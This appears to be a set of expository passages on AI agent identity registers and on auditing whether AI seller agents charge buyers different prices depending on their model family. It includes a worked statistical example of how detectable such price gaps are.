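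The paper proposes choosing between designs based on whom principals have more reason to fear. If the main threat is companies that exploit identity data, a state-held register can protect principals. If the main threat is the state, principals are safer holding their own credentials, though a dishonest one could then refuse to be identified. Where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, the paper advises against a state-held register. It takes no position on whether this is the case in China.

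### Auditing tags that the agents can't see

If a gateway hides the model family and then deletes it, nobody can check whether Qwen agents still pay more. Del Giudice and colleagues would therefore keep the hidden information available for auditing. An auditor needs each agent's tags, the deal it got and its record of completed orders, but not the company's name.

Suppose 500 buyers on Qwen paid $1.27 a hinge on average and 500 on GPT paid $1.24, while individual prices varied with a standard deviation of $0.10. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about

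0.10 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = $0.006,

so a gap of $0.03 is very unlikely to be an accident. If only ten of the 1,000 buyers ran on Qwen, the typical chance difference would be $0.032, and the auditor couldn't distinguish the same gap from luck. Discrimination is therefore hardest to detect against the smallest groups, which are also the ones that tend to lose out in Bruner's and O'Connor's simulations.

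A real gap could arise because the seller's model recognises Qwen's writing, because it responds to another attribute that correlates with the model family, or because Qwen agents bargain badly. To test the first explanation, the auditor could rewrite the buyers' messages in neutral language, keep the offers the same and run the seller's model again. If the gap disappears, the wording was probably responsible.

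The audit conflicts with the protections against misuse. In the Chinese system, each organisation can log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs. This separation stops an official from looking up names at will, but it also makes such lookups harder to detect. A price audit raises a milder version of the problem, because a table of tags and deals can identify a company when only one agent has a particular combination. The gateway could give the auditor only averages for large groups, but those would hide how the smallest groups fare.
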